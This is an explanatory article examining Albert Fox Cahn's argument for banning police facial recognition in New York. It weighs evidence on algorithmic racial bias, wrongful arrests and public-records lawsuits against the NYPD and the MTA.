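# Albert Fox Cahn's case for banning police facial recognition

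## What does Albert Fox Cahn want banned, and why?

Albert Fox Cahn is a New York lawyer and the founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a civil rights group that sues and lobbies to limit surveillance. Since 2019 he has written op-eds, reports and testimony about facial recognition, software that compares faces in images. He has argued since at least 2021 that government should not use it at all, regardless of the rules governing its use.

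Before S.T.O.P., Cahn worked at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, where he advised large companies on technology policy, antitrust law and consumer privacy, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*. In 2025, six years after founding the group, he announced in *A New Chapter For S.T.O.P. & Me* that he would step down as executive director. He said S.T.O.P. had won $44 million in settlements for clients and litigated nearly a dozen freedom of information lawsuits in the previous year. Michelle Dahl, a civil rights attorney, had succeeded him by October. Dahl (2025) told supporters in *Introducing our new Executive Director!* that Cahn had stayed on as a board member and founder in residence. He is also a visiting scholar at Cambridge University. In 2026 he and the philosopher Evan Selinger published *Move Slow and Upgrade*, which argues for incremental improvement over disruptive technology.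 They discussed the book with Hendrix (2026) in *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism*.

### How a police face search works

Most of the dispute concerns searches in which police have a picture of an unknown person and want a name. Manis, Cahn and colleagues (2021), in *Scan City*, a S.T.O.P. report on the New York Police Department (NYPD), break the software's work into three steps. First, the program processes the picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, correcting as far as it can for bad light, low resolution or a turned head. It does this either by generating many versions of the face or by building one standard version. Next, it extracts features, a set of numbers meant to be particular to that face. Early programs measured things like mouth width and ear length, while current ones compute more abstract quantities. Last, the program compares those numbers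 with the numbers for each photo in a gallery of identified people and returns the people who look most similar as candidates.

Users can also set a threshold, a similarity score below which the program discards a possible match. A search with a high threshold may return nobody, while a low threshold returns more candidates, including more false matches, in which the two images show different people.

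Verification uses the same three steps but compares only two images, to check that a traveler matches a passport or that the person holding a phone owns it. It involves one person, who usually knows about it. Live scanning compares the face of everybody who walks past a camera with a watchlist. A police search of a gallery falls somewhere between the two in who gets searched, since everyone in the gallery is a potential suspect during the search.

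In the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy revised that February, the software is only one part of a longer procedure:

1. A detective with a picture of an unidentified suspect, victim or witness submits it with a case or complaint number.
2. A specially trained investigator checks the request against a list of authorized uses and selects a probe image, or asks for a better one.
3. The software compares the probe image with the department's gallery, the "photo repository". It holds arrest and parole photos of people charged with crimes, leaving out sealed arrests.
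4. The investigator compares each candidate with the probe image by eye, looking at features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. The detective runs a background check.
5. Other facial recognition investigators review any possible match, and a supervisor approves or rejects it.
6. The detective gets a report warning that the match alone is not probable cause, and must find corroborating evidence before making an arrest.

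The department does not ask a court for permission first because, it says, it obtained the images lawfully. It also says it does not perform real-time facial recognition or use the technology to monitor and identify people in crowds or at political rallies.

Cahn doubts that human review catches many of the software's mistakes. In *Face it* (NY Daily News, April 2019), he cited the psychologist Gary Wells's research on police lineups, which found that when the real culprit is absent, witnesses tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. Cahn argued that officers reviewing a sheet of candidates would do the same, and the software has already filled the sheet with lookalikes. This seems like a good point, but the statistic he attached to it isn't a good one. Because NYPD searches typically returned more than 200 candidates, he concluded that the system was wrong at least 95.5% of the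 time. (One right answer in 200 would leave 99.5% wrong.) But a candidate list is supposed to consist mostly of wrong people. The relevant figure is how often a wrong person gets through the review and is investigated or arrested.

### The argument, taken apart

Cahn's most compact statement of the case is an op-ed of January 26, 2021, Gotham Gazette's *Expand the School Ban, End the Use of Facial Recognition in New York*, which he wrote with Caroline Magee, then a civil rights intern at S.T.O.P. Read together with what he published over the following weeks, it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

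- The software makes mistakes, and makes more of them on Black, Asian and Native American faces.
- Police misuse it, for example by running a celebrity lookalike or an edited picture as the probe image.
- A false match sends police after an innocent person, and a police encounter can be deadly.
- Software that worked perfectly would still let police identify people at a protest or a house of worship, and follow them around the city.
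- Therefore no warrant requirement or other procedure is enough, and government use has to end.

Of Cahn's premises, the one about error is the most vulnerable to better software. Little of it would be left if error rates fell close to zero for every group, and the NYPD argues that they are moving in that direction, citing major gains in accuracy in federal testing. But the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), an ally of Cahn's in the campaign, observed in its *2021-2022 Legislative Memorandum* (2021) that police galleries often consist of mugshots, and so overrepresent the communities that police arrest most. A false match can only identify someone whose photo is in the gallery. Better software would reduce the number of false matches, but even an algorithm with identical error rates for all groups would produce disproportionately many of them for Black and Latino New Yorkers if they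 make up a disproportionate share of the photos.

Misuse is mostly a matter of conduct. More accurate software might reduce the temptation to doctor a blurry picture, but the obvious remedy is an enforced rule, and the NYPD did prohibit the use of celebrity lookalikes in 2020. Cahn answers that the department has forfeited the benefit of the doubt. In February 2021, he and State Senator Brad Hoylman wrote in the NY Daily News piece *Ban 'digital stop-and-frisk'* that the department "can't be trusted" with the tool. They are predicting its future behavior from its past behavior, and improved accuracy has little bearing on that prediction.

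Cahn and Hoylman put the premise about danger most starkly in the same op-ed, writing that a facial recognition error could escalate to "a knee to the neck", a reference to the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police. This danger makes each false match more harmful, so the premise's weight depends on how many false matches there are, and better software would reduce it. A mistaken eyewitness or an anonymous tip can also bring police to the wrong door, so one would want to compare the wrong leads the software produces with those detectives would have followed without it.

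Cahn's remaining premise is that police can use facial recognition to identify and target people, a danger that grows as the technology becomes more accurate. He and Selinger argued this at most length in The Guardian's *Did you protest recently?*, published in July 2020 during the Black Lives Matter protests. They warned that hundreds of thousands of photos and videos of protesters were online, might stay there indefinitely, and could be searched by police years later. Police could then add the names they found to a database and single those people out for monitoring or for "selective enforcement of unrelated matters" such as minor traffic offenses. Cahn and Selinger quoted Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false match, on the prospect of accurate facial recognition: "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database."

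Cahn and Selinger conceded that nobody knew whether police were tracking that summer's protesters this way, but they argued that police could, and there was some precedent. Baltimore police had used facial recognition to identify and arrest people at the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray, as Manis and colleagues recount. In August 2020 the NYPD used it to identify a Black Lives Matter activist from an Instagram photo, according to the NYCLU. An ordinary search on a still picture was enough in both cases, so the NYPD's assurance that it does nothing in real time doesn't address the concern. The department's statement about crowds and rallies does address it, at least on paper, but its authorized uses include identifying anyone police have a basis to suspect of a crime, with no exception for suspects photographed at a protest.

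In their op-ed, Cahn and Magee go further than this evidence. They write that a single photo can capture the identities of everyone at a political protest. A search of the NYPD's own repository can't do that, because it can only return people with an arrest or parole photo on file. Identifying a whole crowd would take something like the gallery of Clearview AI, a company that copies photos from the web, and the NYPD now allows searches outside its repository only case by case, with the approval of three senior officials. Following a person's every movement for days would also take many searches across many cameras, or live scanning. The department says it has chosen not to use facial recognition in these ways, but it can revise that policy.

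Cahn and Magee support their conclusion less than any other claim in the op-ed. In three sentences, they dismiss warrants, checks and balances, and "more procedures", and call for "a complete and categorical ban". Their premises justify a ban only if we also assume either that police will break whatever rules they are given, or that the tool is too dangerous in their hands even when they follow the rules. Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer regulation if they think it fine to identify a robbery suspect from a clear picture and trust courts to stop other uses.

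### From a condition to a categorical ban

Before he called for an outright ban, Cahn wanted police to stop using facial recognition until there was evidence that it worked fairly. His April 2019 NY Daily News op-ed concluded that the NYPD should not use the technology until it could show how its system worked and prove that it was not biased. He conceded that a high-resolution picture of someone facing the camera would probably get a good match. A month later, two days after San Francisco's supervisors voted for a ban, he said on the radio that New York should follow "until we have evidence that [it] works, that it works equitably". He called this a sensible moratorium, according to the program's summary in WNYC's *San Francisco Banned Facial Recognition. Should New York?* (2019). Unlike a ban, which has no end date, a moratorium lasts only until stated conditions are met.

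Even then, he was concerned about more than accuracy. In the same interview he compared following someone through a series of cameras with following their cellphone, and suggested that courts might treat the two alike. But the Supreme Court ruling he had in mind struck down *warrantless* phone tracking, so the analogy supports requiring a warrant, a remedy he and Magee rejected less than two years later.

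For the rest of 2019 he backed partial measures. In an October column for Gotham Gazette, *Surveillance and the City*, he described three city bills on biometric technology in stores and buildings as "a start", though not the full ban that other cities were passing. That December he testified for the POST Act, a disclosure law, and assured the City Council that it would not stop the NYPD from using new tools. But in *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq*, Cahn (2019) also warned that facial recognition combined with body cameras could turn an ordinary foot patrol into "a warrantless search of thousands of New Yorkers", and that this was worst near protests, health care facilities and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings.

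Cahn was therefore already worried about accurate surveillance before he made the categorical demand, but he later gave that worry more weight. By July 2020 he and Selinger were writing that the technology "should be banned", with no conditions, and in April 2021 he and Panjwani, S.T.O.P.'s policy and advocacy director, wrote in NY Daily News' *Corey Johnson should face the music* that it "cannot be reformed". None of these pieces explains the change. The timing suggests that the 2020 protests and the first publicized wrongful arrests strongly influenced it, but that is a guess.

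Cahn's op-ed with Magee also served to launch Ban the Scan, a campaign that S.T.O.P., Amnesty International, the NYCLU, the Legal Aid Society and others started the same day. According to Amnesty International's *Civil Rights Groups, Lawmakers Call On NYC And NY State* (2021), the groups wanted New York City to ban all city agencies from using facial recognition and the state to pass Senate Bill S79, which Hoylman had introduced that month. The campaign's website had a petition and a form for sending the NYPD comments on its surveillance policies.

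### What S79 would have done

S79, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2021), is less categorical than the op-ed. It would have barred police from acquiring, possessing or using any "biometric surveillance system", which covers voice and gait as well as faces. It would also have stopped officers from asking someone else to run a search for them, and let people go to court over violations. Police could still have used fingerprint and DNA comparisons, and verified their own staff for building or computer access. The bill did not cover other government agencies, so in that respect it was much narrower than the ban on all governmental use that Cahn and Magee wanted.

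The bill's stated reasons are also more tentative. Its findings say that police use "should not currently be permitted" and that more research should come before any decision on whether to authorize it. S79 would have created a task force of twelve to study the question: the heads of the NYPD, the state police and the state's criminal justice agency (or their designees), plus nine appointees with expertise in fields such as privacy, civil rights and criminal defense. The task force would have reported during 2025 on whether police should be allowed to use these systems. If it decided they should, it would have had to propose permitted uses, minimum accuracy standards and audits. Cahn and Magee had said that these kinds of procedures could not be the answer.

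Cahn knew the bill would create a task force to consider policies that might allow "limited use", since he was second author of a paper by Manis and colleagues that describes it. Backing the bill was not necessarily inconsistent, because the prohibition had no end date. The task force could only make recommendations and would have expired 60 days after its report, so if the legislature then did nothing, the ban would have stayed. S79 was thus legally a ban, but much of its reasoning was that of a moratorium, which made it closer to what Cahn had asked for on WNYC in 2019 than to what he was asking for when he endorsed it.

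## How strong is the evidence on racial bias and wrongful arrests?

In their April 2021 op-ed for the NY Daily News, Cahn and Panjwani called facial recognition "deeply biased." They cited a 2018 study for the claim that the algorithms make more errors on dark-skinned people, particularly women, and a 2019 finding by "federal officials" that misidentification was "up to 100 times more likely" for Black and Asian people than for white men. The research is real, but it is weaker evidence about police searches than they suggest.

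The 2018 study is almost certainly *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess whether a face is male or female. According to Manis and colleagues, the programs misclassified light-skinned men less than 1% of the time and dark-skinned women almost 35% of the time. But gender classification sorts a single face into preset categories, without comparing it with any other face. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited such studies against facial recognition algorithms, which the studies hadn't tested. *Gender Shades* is a reason to suspect that other face software also does worse on dark-skinned women, but it doesn't measure how often police get the wrong name.

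A 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) came closer to what police do. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos, at a confidence threshold of 80%. The software falsely matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of them were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. That is roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 white members, a sizable gap, though it is based on only about eleven false matches among members of color.

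The threshold matters a lot, and the ACLU's was lower than Amazon recommended. Amazon had advised police in 2017 to reject matches below 85%, and raised that to 95% and then 99% during 2018. But Manis and colleagues note that Amazon was still privately helping police clients set lower thresholds in 2019. The test therefore shows what a carelessly configured system can do, and some police systems may well have been configured that way.

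### What "up to 100 times" measured

The 2019 finding comes from Grother and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travelers at the border.

False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches, where the software fails to link two pictures of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than three. The hundredfold gap was between people born in different countries, in the application photos. False matches in those photos were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China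 had low false match rates on East Asian faces. On American mugshots, Native Americans had the highest false match rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. But Black people, along with white people, had the lowest rates of missed matches on mugshots.

NIST's announcement, which HSToday relayed, gave a range of 10 to 100 times for one-to-one matching, or verification, with white people as the baseline. The op-ed's sentence wrongly makes white men the baseline. It also misapplies the figure, because a false match in verification typically lets an impostor through and doesn't make anyone a suspect. "Up to" signals that 100 was the top of a range, but a reader wouldn't learn that the range depended on the algorithm. Three months later, Cahn and his co-authors described the result correctly in *Scan City*.

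NIST tested one-to-many searches on an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots and found higher false match rates for Black women. Price (2019) writes in the summary *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that not every algorithm had this problem, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false matches between groups in some highly accurate search algorithms.

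The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, objected that error rates can be low for every group even when the ratio between groups is large. It pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group on US mugshots. This is a reasonable point about verification, but a search compares the probe image with every photo in the gallery. At a rate of 1% per comparison, searching a gallery of millions would produce tens of thousands of false matches.

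### From false matches to candidates

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real police system. Suppose a gallery holds 2 million photos and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery then returns about two wrong candidates on average (2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000). If the false match rate is ten times higher for some group, the same search returns about twenty.

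| False matches per comparison | Wrong candidates per search, on average | Chance of at least one wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | nearly 100% |

In this model, a tenfold gap between groups always means ten times as many wrong candidates. But it can raise the chance of getting at least one wrong candidate from 2% to 18%, or only from 86% to nearly 100%. A ratio like "100 times" is therefore little guide to the risk from a search unless we also know the underlying rate and the size of the gallery. The model assumes that the program compares the probe image with each gallery image separately, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some programs work differently. The model also treats everybody in the gallery as equally likely to cause a false match, although people of the same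 sex, age and ancestry as the person in the probe image are more likely to cause one.

Raising the threshold moves a system up the table but makes it miss more true matches. An operator normally sets one threshold for everybody because the system can't adjust it for the person in the picture, and the same threshold can produce different error rates for different groups.

But many police searches don't use a threshold at all. In what Grother and colleagues call investigation, the threshold is zero and the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all 50 are wrong, whatever the culprit's race. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the algorithm's false match rates are "immaterial" in this setting. The NYPD's policy doesn't mention a threshold, but the lists of more than 200 candidates that Cahn described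 in 2019 suggest a low one or none. If so, we can't learn much about NYPD searches from either the hundredfold figure or a vendor's low error rate at a strict threshold.

The outcome then depends on the people who review the list. Grother and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers compared faces poorly or unevenly, even without time pressure, and in which accuracy depended partly on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person pictured. Racial bias could therefore enter at a step that NIST's software tests don't cover. Review also helps only if police do it, and about a third of some 26,000 NYPD searches skipped a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software.

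### Has the software improved?

The NYPD says that NIST has identified "major improvements" in accuracy over the past five years. It says it uses only algorithms that NIST has evaluated, including for accuracy across demographic groups, and that, with its layers of human review, there are no disparate impacts.

The claim about accuracy has decent support, at least for the best software. The NYPD names Idemia as one of its suppliers. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported in 2022 that the company had announced near-identical false match rates across groups for one of its algorithms. That was Idemia's own reading of a NIST verification test. The same trade publication wrote in June 2026, in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences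 between groups.

But large gaps remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025, updated that December) gives examples from the agency's current one-to-many results, which seem to be for different algorithms. In one, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women.

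NIST warns against applying such ratios to other galleries, because they depend partly on how many people from each group are in the gallery. Its test gallery had more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which inflates the 200-fold gap. It had fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, which shrinks the 19-fold gap. A crude adjustment for group size puts both gaps at around 50 or 60 times.

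So "evaluated by NIST" is a weak assurance, since NIST also evaluates algorithms with gaps like these. The test also used high-quality probe images, similar to visa photos, while police often have a blurry frame from a security camera. With a bad picture, the candidate list may leave out the culprit and contain only lookalikes. Grother and colleagues advised anyone running such a system to measure its accuracy on their own images. Whether the NYPD has done so is part of the dispute over its records.

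In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm police use to search stored images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays coverage by The Guardian. Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and some investigators didn't know that a result was intelligence, not evidence.

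### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In 2025, an NYPD detective investigating a case of public lewdness in Manhattan sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which normally runs facial recognition searches, but it found no match. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match from the Special Activities Unit, part of the department's Intelligence Division, according to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). The Legal Aid Society, New York's largest group of public defenders, wrote this letter to ask the city's inspector general for the NYPD to investigate.

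The candidate was Trevis Williams, a 36-year-old Black father. Williams said he is 6 feet 2 inches tall, while the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Williams was also about 70 pounds heavier, according to Yu and Wessler's April 2026 ACLU article, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Police nonetheless arrested him in April 2025, after an identification procedure that Legal Aid calls "unnecessarily and unduly suggestive".

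Williams was charged with indecent exposure and spent two days in custody. According to his lawyer, Diane Akerman, quoted in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the defense told the district attorney's office it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene, but the prosecution continued. The case was dismissed in July after phone data indicated that he was elsewhere, according to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*. Williams told reporters that he still thinks about what would have happened if he had been required to register as a sex offender.

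The NYPD responded that it doesn't make arrests based solely on facial recognition. That could be literally true here, since an identification procedure came between the match and the arrest. But the software, or the second unit's use of it, had produced a lookalike, and an identification procedure based on appearance is badly suited to catching that mistake. Checking the height difference and the phone data could have caught it.

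### A lead, not an identification

Police departments generally say that a match is only a lead. The NYPD's policy goes further, stating that "no one has ever been arrested solely based on facial recognition results" by the department. As a rule this is sensible, but officers elsewhere have arrested innocent people despite similar rules, and three early cases show how:

- **Nijeer Parks** spent ten days in jail after police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested him in February 2019. They hadn't waited for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.
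- **Michael Oliver** was 25 when Detroit authorities charged him in 2019 with snatching a teacher's phone, as StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest* recounts. He had full sleeves of tattoos, a visible difference from the suspect in the picture.
- **Robert Williams** was driving home from work at the time of the crime for which Detroit police arrested him in January 2020. They held him for 30 hours, and the department later admitted to "sloppy investigative work", according to TechYes.

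In each case, the software produced a false match and the police then skipped an obvious check. Yu and Wessler list 14 wrongful arrests, and by their account at least eight fit this pattern. Besides Parks, Oliver and Trevis Williams, the eight include Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and four people arrested for crimes committed far from where they lived. One of the four, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on an email list for fraud investigators had run the search, and Maryland detectives added only their own impression that she looked like the woman in the pictures.

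Bad detective work explains only part of this, though. Without the search, Maryland police would have had no reason to think of Kimberlee Williams. A false match can also spoil the step meant to catch it. In at least seven cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police put the candidate's photo in a lineup among people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the candidate. Wessler (2024) argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who follow the warning to investigate further can make matters worse this way. This seems right for lineups and for officers comparing photos by eye, but it's much less convincing for alibis, fingerprints or phone records, which don't depend on what the person looks like.

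In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered the rule that a facial recognition match is "only a lead". The suit was brought by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent check. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio's complaint says the department's own policy treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the suit proceed.

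### Why the known cases give no error rate

The ACLU knew of seven wrongful arrests in April 2024, 14 in April 2026 and 15 that June, when it published *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Osorio would be at least the sixteenth, since Kentucky wasn't among the states the ACLU listed in June. The total has doubled in about two years, but that doesn't mean such arrests are becoming more common. The 14 cases on the April 2026 list include one to three arrests a year from 2019 to 2025. Some took years to surface, such as that of Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in 2021.

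Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the Florida suit, are white. This fits Cahn's claim about who gets hurt, but biased software is only one possible explanation. The same pattern could appear if Black people are overrepresented in the gallery or if police run more searches for Black suspects.

Only one of the ACLU's 14 cases, Trevis Williams's, is from New York City. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the last five years, including his, according to The Chief. Both figures can be right, because the ACLU counts only publicly known cases, while Legal Aid counts those its own lawyers have come across. In its August 2025 letter, Legal Aid describes "multiple such cases" but names only Williams, so outsiders can't check the other six. If Legal Aid's figure is right, the ACLU's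 national list is missing at least six cases from New York City alone.

Many cases are probably missing from the count. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that The Washington Post had found eight by January 2025. The Post called them "probably a small sample of the problem" because most departments don't have to disclose that they used the technology. In Miami, police ran 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, but fewer than 7% of defendants learned that facial recognition had played a part, according to the AI Incident Database. An innocent person who doesn't know about the search can't report a false match, and may plead guilty.

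We also lack a suitable denominator for calculating an error rate. Dividing the one public New York case by the more than 22,000 searches that Cahn and Panjwani said the NYPD had run over three years would give a tiny but meaningless number, because the periods differ and most searches probably don't end in an arrest. We also can't count Miami's 136 arrests without a reported conviction as mistakes, because prosecutions fail or drag on for many reasons. To measure the error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of arrests that followed a match and check each one against evidence that doesn't depend on the person's face.

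## What have public records shown about the NYPD and Clearview AI?

Much of what outsiders know about the NYPD's facial recognition comes from records the department didn't release voluntarily. New York's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL) lets anyone request government records and sue an agency that refuses. S.T.O.P. has used the law since 2019, with mixed results.

### From a request to a lawsuit

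An agency has three lawful final answers to a FOIL request. It can release the records, certify that it couldn't find any after a diligent search, or refuse under one of the law's exemptions. S.T.O.P.'s request for NYPD records on the accuracy and bias of facial recognition went through the whole procedure, which Justice Carol Edmead set out in the New York Supreme Court's *Surveillance Tech. Oversight Project v New York City Police Dept* (2021). (In New York, the Supreme Court is a trial court.)

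1. S.T.O.P. sent the request on November 23, 2020. In January an NYPD records officer closed it, saying the department had found nothing.
2. S.T.O.P. appealed inside the NYPD in February 2021. An appeals officer turned it down 12 days later.
3. A requester then has four months to start an Article 78 proceeding, the court action for challenging an agency's decision. S.T.O.P. filed on July 8, two days before its time ran out.
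4. The judge decides whether the agency made an error of law. An agency that claims an exemption has to justify it. One that certifies it found nothing usually wins, unless the requester can point to facts suggesting that the records exist, which earns a hearing.

The certification rule favors the agency, since outsiders rarely know what is in its files. A requester who wins may get only a hearing or an explanation.

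### The subway screen and Times Square

S.T.O.P.'s first case was against the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway. In April 2019, a New York Times employee tweeted a photo of a screen in the Times Square station that showed riders with yellow squares over their faces. S.T.O.P. requested records the next day. MTA headquarters forwarded the request to the subway division, which produced no records and ignored an appeal, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, Inc. -against- Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2020).

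S.T.O.P. sued the MTA in January 2020. The MTA then handed over a few emails and product manuals but withheld other files without saying why. In May, Justice Lynn Kotler ruled that the agency couldn't withhold files without an explanation and awarded S.T.O.P. attorney's fees, as the group announced in *STOP Wins MTA Facial Recognition Lawsuit* (2020).

This was a win on disclosure, but it didn't establish that the subway had facial recognition. An MTA spokesman had said there was "absolutely no facial recognition component to these cameras", according to Biometric Update's *New York MTA sued over alleged use of biometric surveillance tech*. The yellow squares are consistent with that denial, because software can detect a face in a picture without identifying the person. A later S.T.O.P. records suit against the MTA failed outright in December 2023.

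The second case began in October 2019, when S.T.O.P. asked the NYPD for records after a tip that police were using undisclosed biometric surveillance around Times Square. According to S.T.O.P.'s *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, Inc. -against- New York City Police Department* (2020), the NYPD answered that the term "facial recognition" was too ambiguous. That objection is hard to take seriously from a department with a unit that runs such searches. The NYPD rejected S.T.O.P.'s appeal in less than a day, and the group sued in July 2020. S.T.O.P.'s case page lists no ruling.

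The suit produced the most quoted number in the New York debate. In an October 2020 filing asking the court to dismiss the case, the NYPD disclosed 22,069 facial recognition searches between October 8, 2016 and October 8, 2019, the day of S.T.O.P.'s request. Campaigners have sometimes misstated this period. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan New York City* dates the searches to "since 2017", which makes a three-year count look like a running total.

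In the announcement by S.T.O.P. (2020), Cahn said the number proved that the NYPD was using facial recognition "more often and for less serious crimes". One total can't show a trend or how serious the crimes were. However, the NYPD's own question-and-answer page reports 9,850 requests in 2019, well above the average of about 7,400 searches a year in the disclosed period. So "more often" is probably right, although the department may count requests and searches differently.

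The same page reports 2,510 possible matches from the 2019 requests, about one for every four requests. Of these, 797 (32%) were in murders, rapes, felony assaults and robberies, 525 were in grand larcenies, and 1,188 were in crimes the page doesn't name. This supports Cahn's point that police use the technology for much more than serious violence, but the figures can't show whether they were moving toward lesser crimes.

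### Did the NYPD measure its accuracy?

In the suit over accuracy and bias, S.T.O.P. relied on three public NYPD documents: the question-and-answer page, a patrol guide extract from March 2020 and a facial recognition policy from April 2021. These documents referred to outside material that the department had reviewed while writing its rules. S.T.O.P. argued that a department with official protocols against misidentification and bias must have some records about them. The NYPD replied that it hadn't created the outside material and so didn't have to disclose it.

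In December 2021 Edmead rejected S.T.O.P.'s argument that the NYPD had failed to certify a diligent search. But she found that the department's claim to have located no records "cannot be credited", and sent the case to a referee for a hearing on whether more records existed. She didn't order the NYPD to release anything, and she put off deciding on attorney's fees because S.T.O.P. hadn't yet prevailed. *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, Inc. -against- New York City Police Department* (2021), S.T.O.P.'s page on the case, lists nothing after that decision.

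Edmead's reasoning is somewhat imprecise. She described the request as seeking all documents about the NYPD's use of facial recognition, but S.T.O.P. had asked only about accuracy and bias. The April 2021 policy was also written after the period the request covered. The documents made it likely that the NYPD held some relevant records, such as outside studies, but they are much weaker evidence that it had ever measured its own error rate.

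Another lawsuit may have produced stronger evidence. In November 2025, Amnesty International and S.T.O.P. said that newly released records showed the NYPD had stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015, after finding the error rate too high. S.T.O.P.'s request had covered records back to 2005, so if the department tracked accuracy until 2015, it should have found relevant records.

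That doesn't mean anyone lied. The tracking may have been informal, the NYPD may have discarded the results, or the FOIL unit may have searched the wrong files. The groups may also have misread a document. They haven't said what the "error rate" measured, and a high figure would mean little if it was only the share of wrong people on candidate lists.

Both accounts suggest that the NYPD wasn't measuring its own accuracy in 2020. Either it had no accuracy records, or it had stopped tracking accuracy in 2015, though it may have started again later. In 2021, Cahn complained that the department boasted of accuracy but "when we ask for proof, there is none" (quoted in S.T.O.P., 2021). He seems to have been right about this.

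### The records Amnesty won

Amnesty International filed its own records request in September 2020, and S.T.O.P. and the law firm Quinn Emanuel later sued on its behalf. Both groups describe the case as being about surveillance of that summer's Black Lives Matter protests, but the request does not mention protests. Amnesty asked for records on buying facial recognition, drones and other surveillance tools between March and September 2020, policies on how police used some of those tools, and records of a decade of donations from the New York Police Foundation.

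The NYPD first refused the request, citing several exemptions. On appeal, it dropped those reasons and objected that the request was vague and would take too much work, as Justice Laurence Love recounted in the New York Supreme Court's *Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept* (2022). Almost eight months into the lawsuit, on the day its response was due, the NYPD released one contract amendment and the donation records. It said that a search of its email had returned more than 30 million messages.

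The volume was a problem, at least with those search terms, but the two sides had already negotiated the list down to about 2,700 documents. Love found that this "utterly refuted" the NYPD's objection. In July 2022 he told Amnesty to resubmit its request for those documents. The NYPD then had to release each one, redacted where necessary, or explain which exemption covered it. Amnesty International announced that the judge had ordered the police to share 2,700 documents, and Cahn said the ruling was "crystal clear" that they "broke the law". The order is milder than either statement, because Love held that the NYPD hadn't shown that it fully complied, and he left it room to withhold documents.

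Amnesty International USA (2025) published the first findings on November 13, 2025, more than five years after the request. The fullest list is in Amnesty International's *USA*. It includes:

- **Spending.** The NYPD had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, by April 17, 2020, and was spending at least $100,000 more every year.
- **New Year's Eve 2019.** Police ran searches after a report about two men at the Times Square celebration who spoke a Middle Eastern language and weren't dancing. They also targeted people who had posted that New Year's Eve there was "da BOMB".
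- **Music.** In April 2020 police used facial recognition to identify two singers because of what was in their music video.
- **Protest.** In June 2020 they used it to identify a Black Lives Matter protester who had written "cops should die" on social media.
- **An outside company.** Officers worked with the US Marshals Service to hire a facial recognition firm to look into a private Instagram account, against NYPD policy.

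Apart from the few words the groups quote, all of this is their reading of the records. JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal 'surveillance abuses'* attributes the findings to them and includes no response from the NYPD. JURIST also reported that the groups had released the documents, but S.T.O.P.'s case page, updated six days after the announcement, links only to legal filings.

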